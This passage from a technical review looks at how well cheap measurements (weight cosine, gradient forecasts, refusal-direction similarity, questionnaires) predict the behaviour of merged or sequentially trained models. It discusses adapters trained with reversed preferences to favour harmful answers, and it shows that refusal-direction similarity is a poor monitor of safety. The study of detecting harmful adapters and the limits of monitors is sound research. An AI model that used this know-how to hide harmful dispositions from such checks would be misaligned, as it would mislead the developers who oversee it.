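Once the adapters exist, the easiest measurement to make is the cosine similarity between their weight changes, which needs no prompts. But evidence from merging suggests that it predicts the combined result poorly. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image models on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and fitted a weighted sum of 28 measurements of each pair to predict the merged accuracy. On pairs that included a task left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the image model and merging method.

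The most useful measurements compared the gradients of the two models' losses on ten examples per task. Removing them lowered the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while removing the geometry of the task vectors, including their cosine, lowered it by only about 0.01. The best weights also depended on the merging method, so a forecast fitted to plain addition may not work for a more elaborate merge. *SimMerge* applies the idea to language models, using similarity signals to choose the merging method and the order in which to merge up to four models.

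The size of task vectors is a better guide than the angle between them, at least as a warning that their effects may not add. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, the activation changes from two task vectors were roughly additive in all the models when the vectors were applied at up to about 30% of full strength. At full strength, they failed the same test in several models, including both of the 7-billion-parameter models held out for the final check. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports that small weight edits to Qwen-3-4B had nearly additive effects on its loss, with an average error of 4.3%.

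An adapter's weights can also carry signs of what it was trained to do. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) describes 38 adapters made for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some were trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and others with reversed preferences, so that the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. Paul broke each adapter's weight changes into their main directions and trained a classifier on the size, spread and orientation of those directions. Across 24 of the adapted models, the classifier's score had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

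Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the ordinary adapters and the reversed ones. All ten ordinary adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and all 14 reversed ones from preference training, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. Adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences also scored near the maximum, although their models complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. A preference-trained adapter with normal preferences would be a better control. The classifier also rated every adapter Paul built from steering vectors healthier than every preference-trained one, but this is a weak test because the steering adapters made the model incoherent. Paul did not try an adapter trained on two objectives, so nobody knows whether its weights would show both signs.

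The 134-adapter project has better evidence that weight geometry can help predict how mixtures behave. Its researchers steered the model along 72 evenly spaced directions, each a weighted mixture of adapters, and had a judge rate the five traits. Personality in weight space reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between the angle separating two directions and the difference in their trait ratings. A developer could use this to estimate the behaviour of an untested mixture from the nearest tested one. But the directions covered only three dimensions of an earlier version of the project's map, and a third of the directions made the model repeat itself on at least one prompt.

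### Measuring one change in the presence of the other

A forecast of an interaction needs information about how B's change acts on a model that already has A. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, obtain this without building the merged model. They take the model trained for A and calculate how fast its outputs would start to change if B's task vector were added. For a single score s, such as the log-odds of a refusal, the forecast is

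s(θ_A + τ_B) − s(θ_A) ≈ τ_Bᵀ∇s(θ_A)

Using the starting model's gradient instead gives the additive forecast for a small change, τ_Bᵀ∇s(θ₀). The two forecasts differ by approximately τ_AᵀHτ_B, the interaction derived earlier, so the method estimates the interaction from the separate models.

Hidekel and Raviv tested the forecast on all 30 ordered pairs of six image tasks. With B's vector at 40% strength, the forecast loss of accuracy correlated with the actual loss at 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between task vectors. The forecast was wrong by 0.30 percentage points on average, half the error from assuming that accuracy would not change. It also flagged three-quarters of the images whose predicted label changed, and about two-thirds of the images it flagged did change.

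The forecast's accuracy depended heavily on taking the gradient from the right model. The table gives the cosine between the forecast and actual changes in the outputs.

| Models | Gradient from the model trained for A | Gradient from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, image tasks | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa-base, three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M, five language tasks | 0.92 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
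| Pythia-1.4B, two pairs of tasks | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

In the image models, B's effect on A's outputs depended almost entirely on the earlier training for A, so the starting model was nearly useless for forecasting that effect. The starting model was more informative in the Pythia language models, although these were small pilot experiments.

Complete merges were harder to forecast because they move the weights further. Accuracy forecasts from a single gradient calculation were off by an average of 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. Calculating the gradient at two points on the way to the merge reduced the average error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points, but requires running partly merged models.

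Forecasting saves little for a single pair of adapters, because adding them takes almost no compute and the forecast needs test prompts too. It becomes worthwhile when there are many candidate merges, because a developer can store the calculated responses and reuse them. Hidekel and Raviv used one set of stored responses to rank all 57 possible merges of two or more of their six tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual accuracy.

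Nobody has yet applied the method to trained dispositions. In the language pilots, it ranked how much merging changed the model's loss on fixed answers, but it did not predict which of the model's own answers would get worse. That is a serious gap for traits such as warmth and caution, because testers judge them from what the model writes.

### Why similarity to the refusal direction failed

Developers might hope to monitor a disposition by tracking one direction in a model's activations. Earlier work found that a single direction controls much of a model's refusal behaviour, so a fine-tuned model that keeps this direction should still refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on the models from their sequential training experiments. At one middle layer, they subtracted the average activations on 112 harmless prompts from those on 112 harmful ones, then calculated the cosine similarity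 between this difference and the same difference in the original model.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: harmful compliance | Llama: similarity | Llama: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Three tasks, no safeguard | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| With replayed answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| With distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
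| With both safeguards | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Cosine similarity to the original refusal direction measures how far training has turned that direction, but not whether the model became safer. On Mistral, the trained version that best preserved the direction complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, and the one that preserved it least complied with 1.0%. Training without a safeguard and training with replayed answers both turned the direction by a little over 40°, but the first made the model more compliant and the second made it refuse almost all harmful requests. High similarity to the original Mistral is also poor evidence of safety, because the original was not safe.

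Comparing refusal directions would have been an especially misleading way to predict the safety of the model with both safeguards. Its direction was close to that of the model trained with distillation alone, but it behaved much more like the model trained on replayed answers alone. The direction's length was no better as a guide, since it was 2.89 in the original Mistral and 2.85 with both safeguards, despite the large difference in compliance.

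The refusal direction had also stopped controlling most refusals in the Llama model trained on replayed answers. Removing each Llama model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after training on replayed answers. The replay-trained model must have been refusing largely through other mechanisms, which measuring this one direction would not detect.

### Asking the model about itself

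Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than having a judge rate long answers. The 134-adapter project gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to models with each of its 100 main adapters and compared the scores with the judge's ratings of their behaviour. The correlation was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. It was −0.23 for emotional stability, but this figure appears to compare a neuroticism score with a rating of the opposite trait. If so, the negative sign indicates weak agreement.

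The model's tendency to agree with statements distorted the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the untrained model gave an average of 4.64 to the 28 items that describe a trait directly and 2.88 to the 16 that describe its opposite. Across the adapters, this tendency alone predicted neuroticism scores with a correlation of 0.72. An adapter that made the model less likely to agree with statements could therefore appear to have changed its emotional stability.

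*Persona Cartography* used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test whose 1,600 questions describe situations. TRAIT scores separated the high and low adapters in the correct direction for all five traits, while the inventory's scores did so for only two. TRAIT agreeableness scores also correlated at 0.82 with the adapters' positions on the project's warmth factor. But that correlation is between self-report and weight geometry, and it doesn't establish that TRAIT predicts how a merged model will behave in conversation.

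### Predicting the better training order

For sequential training, a developer may want to know which order will work better without running both. Sweeney uses the order difference derived earlier, H_B g_A − H_A g_B, and multiplies it by the gradient g_E of the loss the developer cares about:

σ = g_Eᵀ(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

To leading order, training on A and then B gives a loss that is η²σ higher than training on B and then A. A positive σ therefore means that training on B first gives the lower loss. In the earlier example with one weight, A's best value was 1 and B's was −1, so at the start g_A = −1, g_B = 1 and both second derivatives are 1. If the developer cares about A's loss, σ = (−1) × (−2) = 2, which correctly implies that training on A last is better.

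The rule works well for short runs. Sweeney tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with 1,020 combinations of two text sources and a target, and calculated the score only once, before training.

| Steps on each source | Optimiser | Better order predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain gradient descent | 93.0% |
| 10 | Plain gradient descent | 89.4% |
| 20 | Plain gradient descent | 81.5% |
| 50 | Plain gradient descent | 65.3% |
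| 20 | AdamW | 57.1% |

The rule had little value with AdamW, since guessing would be right half the time. On preference training, which is closer to how developers instil dispositions, the rule's accuracy with plain gradient descent fell from 98.9% after one step to 72.2% after 20. Each stage in the six-order safety experiment lasted 936 steps, far more than Sweeney tested.

*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* calculated the effect of training order from one sample of examples, trained in both orders on a second, and measured the effects on a third. The predicted and actual differences in the weights had a cosine of 0.9987 when the calculation and the training used the same examples, but a median cosine of 0.043 when they used different ones. The test was formally invalid because 73 of the 120 task pairs needed a step size outside the planned range, but the forecast also failed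 on the other 47. A developer who estimates the order effect from a small sample may therefore be measuring a peculiarity of that sample. Sweeney's rule addresses an easier problem, since it predicts only which order is better, not the size of the difference.

Pairwise scores can still be useful for longer sequences. With three sources, Sweeney added the pairwise scores for each of the six possible orders and found the best order in 175 of 200 trials. The runs were again short, and the outcome was a loss on text. A developer could instead target the loss on a set of good refusals, but Sweeney did not test that. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) takes a less theoretical approach, choosing a sequence with a score that combines five considerations, such as how much one task helps the next.

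### Choosing what to test

A correlation of 0.75, like the one Hidekel and Raviv found, is good enough to guide testing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 possible merges, wants to find the 100 that do the most damage, and can test only 200. If the forecasts and the damage are jointly normally distributed, testing the 200 merges forecast to do the most damage would find about 74 of the 100. Choosing by the cosine between task vectors, which had a correlation of 0.12, would find about 26, and choosing at random would find 20.

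Their method is therefore the best candidate for deciding which merges to test, once someone has checked it on dispositions. Persona vectors can help researchers choose which traits to measure, and Nadaf's first-step reading can help them choose which prompts to use. Cosine similarity between weight changes, similarity to the original refusal direction and the Big Five Inventory are too unreliable even for planning tests. None of the predictors can replace a test of the combined model. Even the best would miss about a quarter of the damaging merges in this example, and it has so far succeeded mostly with image classifiers.

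Tests of pairs could also help forecast larger combinations. Ten dispositions form 45 pairs, so a developer could test the starting model, the ten single changes and all the pairs with 56 models instead of 1,024. If there are no interactions beyond pairs, the score of a model with three dispositions is

Y_ABC = Y_AB + Y_AC + Y_BC − Y_A − Y_B − Y_C + Y₀

Forecasts from pairs become less precise as more dispositions are combined, because the measurement errors accumulate. If all the scores have independent errors of equal size, the forecast for three dispositions has a standard error about 2.6 times that of a single score. The factor is 9.5 for five dispositions and about 45 for all ten. With a standard error of 3 percentage points per model, the forecast for three would have a standard error of about 8 points, and the forecast for ten would be useless. A developer could use the pair results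 to choose which sets of three to test, but would have to measure a model with all ten dispositions directly.
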